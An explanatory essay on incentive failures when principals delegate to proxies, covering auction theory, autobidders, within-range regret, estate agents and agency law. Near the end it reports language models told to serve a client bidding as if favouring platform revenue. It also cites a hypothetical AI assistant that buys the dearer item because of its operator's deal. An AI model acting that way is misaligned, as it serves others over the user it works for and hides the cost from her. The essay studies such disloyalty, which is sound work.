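# Sources of incentive failure when a principal delegates decisions to a proxy agent

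## Principals, proxies and the meaning of regret

In economics and game theory, delegation is an arrangement in which one party, the principal, gives instructions and another, the proxy, turns them into actions that affect the principal's interests. Economists usually call the proxy an agent, and for a long time they had in mind people such as managers, brokers and lawyers. Many proxies are now programs. Advertisers use software to bid, and some people have begun to let language models bargain for them.

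Delegation fails when the proxy serves itself or someone else. It can also fail because the principal does better by misreporting its preferences to the proxy. For example, a seller who would accept $400,000 for her house may tell her broker that she needs $450,000. Research on honest reporting goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who asked in 1972 what would give people a reason to share private information truthfully. Mechanism design, the field that grew from his work, supplies most of the vocabulary for studying delegation to a proxy.

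### An advertiser and its autobidder

When someone types a query into a search engine, the engine auctions the space beside the results to advertisers. An advertiser can set its bids by hand, typically one for each group of keywords, or use an autobidder. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes autobidders as software that takes a goal and some limits from the advertiser and computes a separate bid for each query from a prediction of how the ad will perform there. In the oldest product of this type, the advertiser gives a daily budget and a list of keywords, and the software tries to get as many clicks as the budget will buy. In a newer one, the advertiser sets a target cost per acquisition, which is the most it will pay on average for a sale or a sign-up. Google's *About automated bidding* recommends such a target to advertisers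 who lack the time to set a bid for every keyword.

Here the advertiser is the principal and the autobidder is the proxy. The advertiser's type is what it privately knows about its own wants, for instance that a new customer is worth $200 to it. Its report is what it tells the autobidder, which need not match its type. A simple model represents the type as a true value v, the report as a stated value t and the action as a bid b. Real reports are more often budgets and targets, but these can also be misreported, as when an advertiser willing to pay $50 per sale enters $40.

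A broker fits the same description. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's introduction to the 2007 economics prize, describes an owner, Erika, selling a piano to a buyer whose valuation she does not know. If Erika hires a broker, her type is the lowest price she would accept, her report is the figure she gives the broker, and the action is the asking price. If the broker asks exactly the figure she reports, she gains nothing by reporting honestly, because at her lowest acceptable price she does not care whether the piano sells.

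Language-model assistants take much richer reports. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week trial at the company's San Francisco office, the model Claude bought, sold and negotiated on behalf of employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 people took part, each with a $100 budget, and Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers were the report, and the offers and counter-offers Claude then made were its actions.

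### Two auction formats and a worked example

Whether an honest report serves the advertiser depends partly on the auction. In the two formats that matter most, each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Search engines have long sold ad space by second-price rules, while Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, as Aggarwal and colleagues note.

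In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the other bidders do. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins. Suppose a bidder values the item at 200. Raising its bid to 250 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between 200 and 250, in which case it wins but pays more than the item is worth to it. Lowering its bid to 150 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between 150 and 200, in which case it misses a profitable purchase. The economist William Vickrey proved this result in 1961, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) sets out his argument.

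A first-price auction has no dominant strategy. A bidder that bids its full value gains nothing even when it wins, because it pays what the item is worth to it. To profit, it has to bid less, which lowers the price it would pay but also its chance of winning, so the best bid depends on the competition.

An example from Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, makes this trade-off exact. An advertiser with value v = 200 faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of b therefore wins with probability b/300. Under the first-price rule a win is worth v − b, so the expected payoff is

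(v − b) × b/300.

The payoff is zero at b = 0 and b = 200, and highest halfway between, at b = 100, where it equals 100 × 100/300 = 33.33. The same calculation gives a best bid of v/2 for any value v up to 600.

| Bid | Chance of winning | First-price payoff | Shortfall from 33.33 | Second-price payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/6 | 25.00 | 8.33 | 29.17 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 33.33 | 0 | 50.00 |
| 150 | 1/2 | 25.00 | 8.33 | 62.50 |
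| 200 | 2/3 | 0 | 33.33 | 66.67 |
| 250 | 5/6 | −41.67 | 75.00 | 62.50 |

The last column applies the second-price rule to the same rival. There the payoff peaks at 200, the advertiser's true value.

### Regret, best response and equilibrium

The fourth column of the table shows regret, which is the best payoff available minus the payoff obtained, with the other players' behaviour held fixed. An advertiser whose autobidder bids 150 in the first-price auction has a regret of 8.33. If the autobidder bids the full 200, the regret is 33.33, which equals the best payoff available.

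In ordinary speech, a bidder who paid 100 and then learned that the rival had bid 60 would regret the 40 or so it could have saved. Regret as defined here averages over the rival's possible bids before anyone knows them, so the bid of 100 has no regret. For computer scientists who study learning algorithms, regret is the gap between an algorithm's total payoff over many rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. They call an algorithm "regret-minimizing" if the average gap per round shrinks towards zero.

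A best response is an action with zero regret. In the example, the advertiser's best response to its rival is to bid 100. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. When players have private information, as bidders do, the corresponding concept is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its expected payoff given its own type.

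Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 600, and each bids half their value. Each then faces a rival bid spread evenly between 0 and 300. Bidding half one's value is the best response to such a bid, so neither bidder has any regret.

The second-price auction's advantage for the advertiser in the table, 66.67 against 33.33, depends on holding the rival's bids fixed. A rival that bids half its value under the first-price rule would do best to bid its full value under the second-price rule, so its bids would range from 0 to 600. An advertiser bidding 200 would then win one time in three and pay 100 on average when it won, for an expected payoff of 33.33, the same as in the first-price auction. Vickrey's revenue-equivalence theorem, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also explains, establishes that the seller's expected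 revenue is the same in both formats when bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution.

### Honest reports and the revelation principle

A mechanism, in Hurwicz's sense, is a rule that takes messages from the participants and assigns an outcome. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice. Hurwicz's own version required honesty to be best whatever the others reported, as it is in a second-price auction. A weaker version, used in much of the later work, requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too.

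Reasonable-looking arrangements can fail even the weaker test. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a mediator between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with even odds for each. The mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between. A seller who values the object at $0 and reports this honestly will sell for $10 to one type of buyer and $50 to the other, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average of $45, so he lies. Myerson shows that a different plan can remove the incentive to lie, but only by letting some mutually beneficial trades fail. Under the best symmetric plan, this happens one time in twelve.

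According to the revelation principle, a trustworthy mediator could in theory produce the same results as any equilibrium of any institution, however much lying goes on in it, by asking everyone for the truth. The mediator works out what each person, given that truth, would have done in the original institution, lies included, and does it for them. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator because, as Myerson puts it, anyone who could would have had reason to lie to himself in the original game, and in equilibrium nobody does.

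In the first-price example, the equilibrium strategy is to bid half one's value, so the mediator bids t/2 when an advertiser reports t. An advertiser with value 200 who reports 200 gets the bid of 100 it would have chosen without the mediator. Reporting 300 leads to a bid of 150 and reporting 100 leads to a bid of 50, and either lie cuts the payoff to 25.

If the mediator is replaced with an autobidder that bids whatever value it receives, an honest report of 200 earns nothing, while a false report of 100 earns 33.33. This autobidder follows its instructions exactly and favours nobody, yet it does not provide the revelation principle's guarantee that honest reporting is optimal. Honesty is optimal with the mediator because the mediator uses the honest report to play the principal's own best strategy. With any other proxy, honesty is optimal exactly when no false report would lead the proxy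 to an action that is better for the principal.

Dube argues that the principle went unused as a practical design for four decades because it requires things designers rarely have: the equilibrium, knowledge of everyone's beliefs and payoffs, a trusted party to run the procedure, and a channel through which people can describe their type in full. Dube says modern delegation supplies all of these, with software that learns from data how to play and a platform that commits to running the published rules. But that commitment covers only the rules, so a platform can run its auction exactly as announced while the proxy it provides pursues something other than the advertiser's payoff. Whether to be honest with one's own proxy therefore depends on the particular proxy.

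### What "incentive failure" can mean

The phrase "incentive failure" runs together three questions, and their answers can differ.

An autobidder may belong to the advertising platform or to an outside firm. A platform earns more when its customers bid more, so its autobidder may not act in the advertiser's interest. Suppose an autobidder bids three quarters of the value the advertiser states. If the advertiser states 200, the autobidder bids 150, and the advertiser's regret is 8.33. The platform's interest in revenue could cause this loss, but so could a wrong estimate of the rival's bids, and the regret would be the same in either case. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, expect that where a platform's software serves advertisers poorly, another company will offer something better. That expectation is reasonable only if advertisers can tell when this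 happens.

An advertiser using the three-quarters autobidder gains by misinforming it. By reporting 133.33 instead of 200, the advertiser gets the bid of 100 that it wanted and recovers the whole 8.33 of regret. A broken autobidder that bids 50 whatever the report also has a regret of 8.33, but no report recovers any of it, so the advertiser has no reason to lie. Two proxies can therefore cost their principals the same amount but give them different incentives to misreport. Dube calls the part of the loss that a better-chosen report could recover "within-range regret".

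The discussion of the two autobidders has so far held the rival's bids fixed, but a rival that also uses software may change its bids in response. Kolumbus and Nisan find that the textbook result reverses when learning programs bid against one another over many rounds. Users can then gain by misreporting their values to their own programs in second-price auctions, but not in first-price ones. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, point out that the same set of reports can lead the autobidders to any of several equilibria, some better for a given advertiser than others. An advertiser deciding whether to report honestly therefore has to compare two ranges of outcomes, and a cautious advertiser may rank them differently from an optimistic one.

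## What a principal gains by misinforming its own proxy

In July 2026 Dube published a model that gives the amount a principal can recover by misinforming any proxy. For example, an advertiser can recover 8.33 by understating its value to an autobidder that bids three quarters of the stated value, but nothing if the autobidder always bids 50.

The principal in the model has a type v, and the proxy is a fixed rule that turns each report t into an action p(t). The reachable range is the set of actions that some report would produce. An autobidder that bids three quarters of the stated value and accepts any report from 0 to 400 can reach every bid from 0 to 300. An autobidder that always bids 50 can reach only that bid.

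Let U(a, v) be the expected payoff of action a to a principal of type v. The expectation is over whatever the principal does not know about the other players, assuming those players report honestly to their own proxies.

### Why the gain equals the within-range regret

The manipulation gain G is the most that a principal of type v can add to its payoff by changing its report:

G(v) = [highest U(p(t), v) over all reports t] − U(p(v), v).

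Within-range regret W has the same form, except that the search runs over actions:

W(v) = [highest U(a, v) over all actions a in the reachable range] − U(p(v), v).

G and W are equal because a principal who chooses a report is in effect choosing an action from the proxy's reachable range. Both formulas subtract the payoff from an honest report, so we only need to show that the terms in brackets are equal. The proxy responds to any report t with p(t), which is in the range by definition, so no report can earn the principal more than the best action in the range. That best action is in the range only because some report produces it, and a principal who sends that report earns the action's payoff. The best report therefore earns the principal as much as the best reachable action, so G = W.

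W is never negative, because the range includes the honest action. Honest reporting is optimal when no other report would give the principal a better result, which means G = 0. This happens exactly when W = 0. A loyal proxy meets this condition for every type of principal, because it always picks the best action it can take for the reported type.

The proof does not depend on auctions. Erika's broker asks exactly the price she reports for her piano. Suppose she would accept as little as $1,000, and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between $1,000 and $2,000. If she reports honestly, she makes no profit. If she reports $1,500, she has an even chance of a $500 profit, worth $250 on average. No other asking price does better, so the broker's W at her type is $250.

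### Value-faithful and constant proxies

A value-faithful proxy bids whatever value the advertiser reports, so an honest report leads it to bid the advertiser's true value. If the proxy accepts any report, the advertiser can get it to place any bid.

In a second-price auction, that bid is a dominant strategy, so the proxy has W = 0 for every advertiser, even if rivals change their bids.

In a first-price auction, every advertiser has a reason to lie to the same software. Against the rival from the earlier example, an advertiser with value 200 earns nothing by reporting honestly and 33.33 by reporting 100, so W = 33.33. For any value v up to 600, an honest report earns nothing and the best bid, v/2, earns v²/1200. W is 8.33 for an advertiser with value 100 and 75 for one with value 300.

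W therefore depends on the game and the principal's type as well as on the proxy. When a platform switches from second-price to first-price rules, as Google did with its ad exchange, users of any value-faithful proxy on it gain a reason to misreport, even if the bidding software stays the same.

A constant proxy takes the same action whatever the report. Its range contains only that action, so W = 0 in every game, however bad the action is. For example, an autobidder that always bids 300 wins every first-price auction against the example's rival, and an advertiser with value 200 loses 100 each time. The advertiser could have gained 33.33, so its regret is 133.33, but misreporting wouldn't help because the software ignores the report. A platform could therefore truthfully tell its customers that they would gain nothing by lying to such software.

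### Splitting the shortfall

The constant proxy's regret has to go somewhere in the accounts, and W leaves it out. Call the whole gap between the best payoff over all actions and the payoff from an honest report the total shortfall. Adding and subtracting the best reachable payoff divides it into two parts:

total shortfall = (best payoff over all actions − best reachable payoff) + (best reachable payoff − honest payoff).

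The first bracket is the out-of-reach loss and the second is W. The split is exact for every type because the best reachable payoff cancels.

Suppose an autobidder bids a quarter of the value reported to it and accepts reports up to 320, so its bids range from 0 to 80. An advertiser with value 200 uses it in a first-price auction against the usual rival. An honest report produces a bid of 50 and an expected profit of 25. The advertiser does best by reporting 320, which produces a bid of 80 and an expected profit of 120 × 80/300 = 32. If the autobidder could bid any amount, the best bid would be 100, with an expected profit of 33.33. Misreporting therefore recovers 7.00 of the 8.33 shortfall from honest reporting, and no report can recover the remaining 1.33.

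Other advertisers who use the same software divide their losses differently:

| Advertiser's value | Honest bid | Total shortfall | Within-range regret (W) | Out-of-reach loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| 160 | 40 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 8.33 | 7.00 | 1.33 |
| 240 | 60 | 12.00 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 280 | 70 | 16.33 | 4.33 | 12.00 |
| 320 | 80 | 21.33 | 0 | 21.33 |

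The total shortfall is always a quarter of the best available payoff, so it grows steadily with the advertiser's value, but the gain from misreporting, W, does not. An advertiser with a value of up to 160 can recover the whole shortfall by reporting twice its value. Above 160, its best option is to report 320, which differs less from an honest report as its value approaches 320. W peaks at about 7.1, for a value near 213, and then falls to zero. Judged only by W, the autobidder would appear to suit advertisers with a value of 320 perfectly, although they lose more than any others in the table.

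Total shortfall measures how well the proxy plays the auction for an honest advertiser, while W measures how well it matches its available actions to the reports it receives. A proxy can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For instance, an autobidder that bids 55% of the stated value is nearly optimal in the first-price example. It bids 110 for an advertiser with value 200, which loses only 0.33 of the available 33.33. But all of that loss is within-range regret, which the advertiser could recover by reporting a value of about 182. The autobidder that always bids 300 plays far worse, but the advertiser has no reason to lie to it because the report doesn't affect the bid.

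The two kinds of loss also have different remedies. An advertiser can recover W on its own by sending a different report. To recover the out-of-reach loss, it needs software with a wider range of actions, or it has to bid by hand. Caps and filters can shrink the proxy's range of actions, which adds another term to the split.

### A parallel in statistical learning

Statisticians divide the error of a learning program in much the same way. The program uses a limited sample to choose a prediction rule from a class, such as all straight lines. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) splits the gap in expected error between the chosen rule and the best conceivable rule into two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best conceivable rule and the best rule in the class, and estimation error is the gap between the best rule in the class and the chosen rule. If the reachable range takes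 the place of the class of rules, approximation error corresponds to out-of-reach loss and estimation error to W.

The parallel extends to the trade-off in statistics, where a larger class usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. Accepting a wider range of reports can similarly shrink the part of an advertiser's loss that it can't avoid and increase the part it could avoid by lying. Suppose the quarter-bidding autobidder accepted reports only up to 200. Its highest bid would be 50, and an advertiser with value 200 could recover none of its 8.33 shortfall. With a limit of 320, the advertiser could recover 7.00 by lying but not the other 1.33, and with a limit of 400 it could recover the full 8.33. The honest advertiser gets 25 in all three cases.

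Unlike W, estimation error arises because the sample is limited, and it tends to shrink as the sample grows. A proxy that follows a fixed rule does not improve with data, so its W can last indefinitely. A principal may also know which report would serve it better, whereas nobody running a learning program knows which rule in the class is best.

*Statistical Learning Theory* also gives "bias" and "variance" as statisticians' names for approximation and estimation error. According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), the pairs are similar but not identical, and the difference matters for proxies. Variance is how much a program's output changes from one sample to the next. The quarter-bidding autobidder has no variance, because the same report always produces the same bid, but its W is still 7.00.

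### Regret at the worst type

In Dube's paper, total regret, R, is the shortfall of whichever type fares worst, which is easy to confuse with the total shortfall in the split. For the quarter-bidding autobidder, the type that fares worst is an advertiser with value 320, so R = 21.33. The out-of-reach loss is 1.33 for an advertiser with value 200 and 21.33 for the one with value 320. Subtracting the 7.00 that the advertiser with value 200 can recover from R gives 14.33, which matches neither loss. R gives only an upper bound on W at any type.

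The inequality implies that if no type loses more than some small amount when everyone reports honestly, no principal can gain more than that amount by misreporting. A proxy that plays its principal's equilibrium strategy has R = 0, so W = 0, which is the revelation principle's guarantee for Myerson's mediator. Dube's version extends this guarantee to proxies that play almost as well as the mediator. However, a small W does not imply a small R. The constant proxy has W = 0 at every type, but its R can be large.

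To estimate the typical gap between R and W, Dube generated 60,000 random games with private information and gave the proxies random ranges. W was below R in 58% of the games and zero in 20%. On average R was 1.64 and W was 1.17, so a principal who took R as the reward for lying would have overestimated it by about 40%. Because R refers to the worst type, the difference of 0.47 does not measure the average out-of-reach loss.

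Dube also computed G and W with separate code and found them equal in every game. Since the proof allows no exceptions, the match mainly tests the code. The percentages depend on how Dube drew the games, and companies do not design bidding software at random, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real advertisers have a reason to lie. They do show that W and R routinely differ, even in games that were not specially constructed to make them differ.

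### Is the result more than a definition?

The proof of G = W takes a few lines, and a sceptic could say it only restates the definition of "reachable". Versions of the claim that honesty is optimal exactly when W = 0 are also decades old.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces one of them to the Soviet control theorist Vladimir Burkov, who began in 1969 to study organizations in which a central planner asks each unit about itself and then assigns it a plan. Units are tempted to shade their answers. To remove the temptation, Burkov proposed that the planner give each unit the plan that would be best for it if its answer were true. He called this the fair play principle. In 1985 Burkov and Enaleev proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for every unit if and only if each has a set of possible plans that its own report cannot alter, and always receives the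 plan in that set that is best for it according to its report. The textbook proof takes this set to be all the plans the unit could obtain by changing its report, which is the same as the reachable range.

Economists know the same characterization as the taxation principle, and Novikov credits Peter Hammond with a version for large economies. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) applies it to systems that assign applicants to institutions. An applicant's menu is the set of institutions she could get by varying her report, given everyone else's reports. Honesty is always optimal for her if and only if she always receives her favourite institution on the menu. The argument is short enough to give to applicants. Their report cannot change the menu, and an honest report gets them the best institution on it.

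The difference between the two auction formats also comes from the menu. In a second-price auction, the menu is to win at the highest rival bid or to lose, and an honest bid always gets the better outcome. In a first-price auction, the menu includes winning at any price above the highest rival bid, and an honest winner pays its full value even though it could have won for less.

Part of what Dube adds is a change of setting. Burkov's planner and the matching system are the institutions that decide the outcome, and the theorems are about how to design them. A proxy stands between a person and an institution whose rules may be sound. Several proxies can bid in the same auction, and each gives its own principal different incentives to be honest or not. Whether advertisers will be honest with their software therefore depends on the software as well as the auction.

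Dube's result also gives the size of the gain from misreporting, W. The older theorems classify rules by whether they make honesty optimal, and in a first-price auction both the 55% autobidder and the value-faithful one fail that test. For an advertiser with value 200, however, W is 0.33 with the 55% autobidder and 33.33 with the value-faithful one. Few people would bother to work out a false report to gain 0.33. W is also an expected gain for a single type, whereas the older theorems require honesty to be best for every type and against every set of reports by others.

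The sceptic's other objections are correct. Computing W takes the same information as computing G, so the identity saves no work. It also doesn't explain why a proxy would respond badly to honest reports. Divided loyalty, limited skill and incomplete instructions can each make W positive, and the value of W doesn't show which of them is responsible.

### Other principals and their reports

How much a principal gains by misinforming its proxy depends on what the other principals tell theirs. Suppose two advertisers use value-faithful autobidders in a first-price auction, and each has a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 600. If the rival reports honestly, its bids range from 0 to 600, and an advertiser with value 200 can gain 16.67 by reporting 100. If the rival reports half its value, its bids range from 0 to 300, and the gain doubles to 33.33.

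The best report is half the true value in both cases. When both advertisers send it, neither can do better by changing its report, and each autobidder bids what its owner would have bid directly. This is an example of a general result that Dube proves. When the proxies follow fixed rules, the principals who send them reports are playing the original game, except that each can use only the actions within its proxy's range. Value-faithful autobidders that accept any report leave every action available, so the auction ends as it would have without them, even though every advertiser understates its value.

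If W = 0 for every principal when the others are honest, then honest reporting by all principals is an equilibrium, though there may be others. A principal who expects others to misreport has to recalculate its best report, unless honesty is best whatever the others do, as it is with value-faithful proxies in a second-price auction.

All of this assumes that the other proxies' rules stay fixed. The assumption fails when those proxies learn from their rivals' bids. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in second-price auctions, a principal can then still gain by misreporting to its own proxy, even if that proxy has no regret. Dube presents the identity as unifying the earlier results on autobidding, but that claim is too strong for this result, because the advertiser's gain comes from a change in the rival's bids, which W excludes by definition.

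The assumption is safest where each participant is small relative to the market. Novikov cites a result by Roberts and Postlewaite about markets in which people state how much they would buy or sell at given prices. With a limited number of participants, somebody can usually gain by misstating these amounts to move the price, but each person's gain shrinks towards zero as the market grows. An advertiser competing with thousands of others for a common search term is closer to the large-market case than one with a single serious rival.

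### What the principal has to know

A principal can gain all of W only if it knows which report produces the best reachable action, but users of commercial bidding software rarely know the rule the software follows.

Suppose an advertiser with value 200 enters the first-price auction from the example and thinks its autobidder is equally likely to be value-faithful or to bid half the stated value. An honest report earns nothing in the first case and 33.33 in the second, for an average of 16.67. The best single report is 120. A value-faithful autobidder then bids 120 and earns 32, while one that halves its reports bids 60 and earns 28, so the average is 30 and the gain over honesty is 13.33. W is 33.33 for the value-faithful autobidder and zero for the other, which averages 16.67. The advertiser gains 3.33 less than that because it must choose one report for both cases. When a principal is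 unsure how its proxy will behave, the average W is a ceiling on what it can gain by misreporting.

Experience can narrow the gap. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) models participants who face the same mechanism repeatedly and can therefore learn how their reports affect their chances of each outcome. An advertiser who runs campaigns every week could learn similarly by entering a different value each week and comparing the results. But the results depend on the other bidders as well as on the advertiser's own software, and the advertiser loses money on each experiment that goes badly. Dube's model assumes that reporting costs nothing. If finding the right report costs more than W, the advertiser does better to be honest even though W is positive.

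People try to steer their own software without fully knowing how it works. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment on a music service, where the listener is the principal, the recommendation algorithm is the proxy and listening behaviour serves as the report. Participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers had told them about how the algorithm worked and whether they would receive personalized recommendations. In a survey afterwards, participants said they did similar things on the platforms they used in daily life, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it.

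This is good evidence that people adapt their reports to what they believe about a proxy, but weaker evidence that they have a positive W and recover it. The participants' beliefs about the algorithm may have been wrong, and someone who hides information may care more about privacy than about better recommendations. Behaviour meant to help the algorithm is also hard to classify. A listener who skips a song she likes so that the algorithm doesn't overreact is misreporting one preference to convey another.

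The software's designer also faces a knowledge problem, because the software can choose the best action only for the kind of principal the designer assumed. In *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), users state what a post is worth to them, and an autobidder spends their budget on places in other people's feeds, choosing the bid that maximizes their payoff over the current round and the next. Users cannot gain by misreporting if the platform estimates next-round values accurately and they care only about the short term. But a user who plans to leave the platform does better to misreport, presumably by overstating what her current post is worth so that the autobidder spends more of her budget now. The next round is worth nothing to her, but the autobidder still plans for it, because even an honest report of the post's value does not include her plan to leave.

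## Divided loyalty, limited skill and incomplete instructions

An advertiser whose autobidder bids 150 when it should bid 100 loses 8.33, whether the platform wanted the higher bid or the software's designer made a mistake. But the cause determines which remedy will work and, in a different auction, can also determine whether the advertiser should overstate or understate its value.

### Two explanations for the same bid

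Suppose a platform programs its autobidder to maximize the advertiser's expected profit plus a share k of the advertiser's expected payment. The rival's bid is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. In a first-price auction, an autobidder that receives a report of t therefore maximizes

(t − b) × b/300 + k × b × b/300.

The first term is the advertiser's profit and the second is the weighted payment. The sum peaks at b = t/(2(1 − k)). With k = 0, the autobidder bids half the reported value, which is the best bid for the advertiser. With k = 1/3, it bids three quarters of the reported value. As before, an advertiser with value 200 has a within-range regret W of 8.33, which it can eliminate by reporting 133.33.

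A slight bias costs the advertiser little, because the loss grows with the square of the excess bid. With k = 0.1, the autobidder bids 111.11 and the advertiser loses only 0.41, but its expected payment to the platform rises by 7.82. With k = 1/3, the expected payment rises from 33.33 to 75. A platform can therefore collect much more revenue by introducing a bias that its customers would struggle to notice.

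Suppose a second autobidder gives no weight to the platform's revenue, but its designer has wrongly concluded that three quarters of the value is the best bid. It responds to every report exactly as the biased one does, so the two have the same reachable range, the same W for every advertiser and the same best false report. Nobody could tell them apart by running more first-price auctions against this rival.

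In a second-price auction, the biased autobidder and the one with the fixed rule bid different amounts. If the rival bids c and the advertiser wins, the advertiser pays c, so a win adds t − c + kc to the biased autobidder's total. This is positive as long as c is below t/(1 − k), which is 300 when t = 200 and k = 1/3. The biased autobidder therefore bids 300, while the one with the fixed rule still bids 150.

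The result depends on the kind of mistake the designer made. A designer who thought the advertiser faced three such rivals instead of one would also set the autobidder to bid three quarters of the value in a first-price auction, because that is the best bid against three. In a second-price auction, the number of rivals doesn't affect the best bid, so this autobidder would correctly bid 200.

| Autobidder, for an advertiser with value 200 | First-price bid | Second-price bid | Second-price payoff | Second-price W | Best second-price report |
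|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives weight 1/3 to the payment | 150 | 300 | 50.00 | 16.67 | 133.33 |
| Always bids three quarters of the report | 150 | 150 | 62.50 | 4.17 | 266.67 |
| Assumes three rivals | 150 | 200 | 66.67 | 0 | 200 |

If an advertiser moved to the second-price auction and kept reporting 133.33, it would do as well as possible with the biased autobidder. With the fixed rule, the same report would produce a bid of 100, but the advertiser should overstate its value to get a bid of 200.

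The test is better at ruling out divided loyalty than at proving it. First-price bids of three quarters of the value imply k = 1/3, which predicts a second-price bid of 300. Any other bid shows that the platform did not program this particular bias. A bid of 300 fits the bias, but a programming error could also produce it.

The two causes also call for different responses over time. If the designer of the fixed-rule autobidder corrects it to bid half the report, an advertiser that still reports 133.33 gets a bid of 66.67 and loses 3.70. A platform that profits from a biased autobidder has no reason to correct it, so the advertiser would do better to switch to software from a firm that does not share in the advertiser's payments.

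### Does W measure misalignment?

Dube describes W as a measure of a proxy's misalignment because a loyal proxy always has a W of zero. But loyalty in Dube's sense depends only on how well the proxy's actions suit the reported type, so a designer's arithmetic mistake counts as disloyalty. An autobidder that always bids 300 counts as loyal, even if the platform chose that figure to raise its revenue. W therefore does not show whether anyone's interests conflict.

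Dube's own experiment illustrates the difficulty. Dube had 25 language models bid for a client, told them to maximize only the client's surplus, and capped the bids they returned. Seventeen of the models had an average W of 5.79. Some smaller models scored lower, down to 2.24, which Dube attributes to imprecise bidding rather than better service. In a variant with a menu of bids, GPT-4o usually chose three quarters of the client's value, as an autobidder with k = 1/3 would, although its instructions mentioned only the client's interest.

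Dube accepts that W leaves this question open, and says the framework's most consequential open problem is certifying which objective a proxy pursues. "Misdirection" would be a safer name for what W measures, because it describes how badly a proxy's actions fit its reports and doesn't imply a motive.

### Estate agents who sell their own houses

Estate agents offer a more direct test of divided loyalty because they sometimes sell their own houses, which makes them both principal and proxy and removes the conflict of interest. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared these sales with agents' sales for clients. After they adjusted for the recorded features of the houses, agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

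Commission can explain such a gap. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price and a client has an offer of $300,000. Waiting for an offer 3.7% higher would bring in another $11,100, of which the agent would get $167. Another week or two of showings could easily cost the agent more than that. An agent selling her own house would keep the whole $11,100.

The agent can cause this loss without disobeying anyone. Levitt and Syverson theorize that agents, who know more about the market than their clients, persuade them to sell too cheaply and too quickly. A client who believes this advice truthfully tells the agent that she will accept $300,000. She could do better by insisting on more, but only if she knew what the house would fetch, which is partly what she hired the agent to tell her.

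Agents may also own better houses, as Levitt and Syverson warned. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tested this explanation with sales in Atlanta and Phoenix. Their first estimates, which ignored the written descriptions in the listings, put the premium on agent-owned houses at 3% to 4%, much as in the earlier study. They then used a statistical procedure to select words and phrases that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. This produced a list of about 600 for each city, compared with the 61 that Levitt and Syverson had used.

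Searching for both kinds of phrase matters because a procedure that selected only predictors of price would tend to drop mentions of new paint or new appliances, which are common in listings for agents' own houses but predict price only weakly. The estimated premium for those houses would then include value that came from the improvements. With the descriptions included, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. In simulations, the method reliably detected price effects large enough to matter, so the Atlanta result is unlikely to be due to a weak test.

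These results weaken the case that agents sell their clients' houses too cheaply, but they don't show that agents serve their clients as well as they serve themselves. An agent might repaint her own house before listing it but not advise her clients to do the same, and a comparison of equally well-painted houses would miss this difference in service.

*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* puts the premium for sellers with a real estate licence at about 1.6%, or $3,200. Their spouses, siblings and parents get about the same premium. An agent may work harder for a brother than for a stranger, but the brother also gets better information, so his premium could come from either. The premium is larger for people with training in appraisal and smaller where public property records are more informative, which suggests that it comes from better information.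 The later estimates suggest that divided loyalty costs clients less than 2% of the price, and possibly nothing.

### The duty of loyalty

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, makes loyalty a duty in its own right. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes this duty as stated in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Human agents must act for the principal's benefit and may not use their position to gain a material benefit for themselves. Suppose a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached the duty, even though the principal got what he asked for at a price he had agreed to pay.

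The Restatement has a separate duty of care, competence and diligence for agents who mean well but do the job badly. A court must therefore consider the cause of a loss as well as its size, and it can examine payments and correspondence that an observer of the agent's purchases would not see.

Riedl and Desai illustrate an AI assistant's duty of loyalty with a user who asks it to buy an item for less than $500. The assistant finds one seller offering the item for $450 and another for $425, and buys from the first because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer. A limit of $430 would have saved her $25, but she had no way of knowing that.

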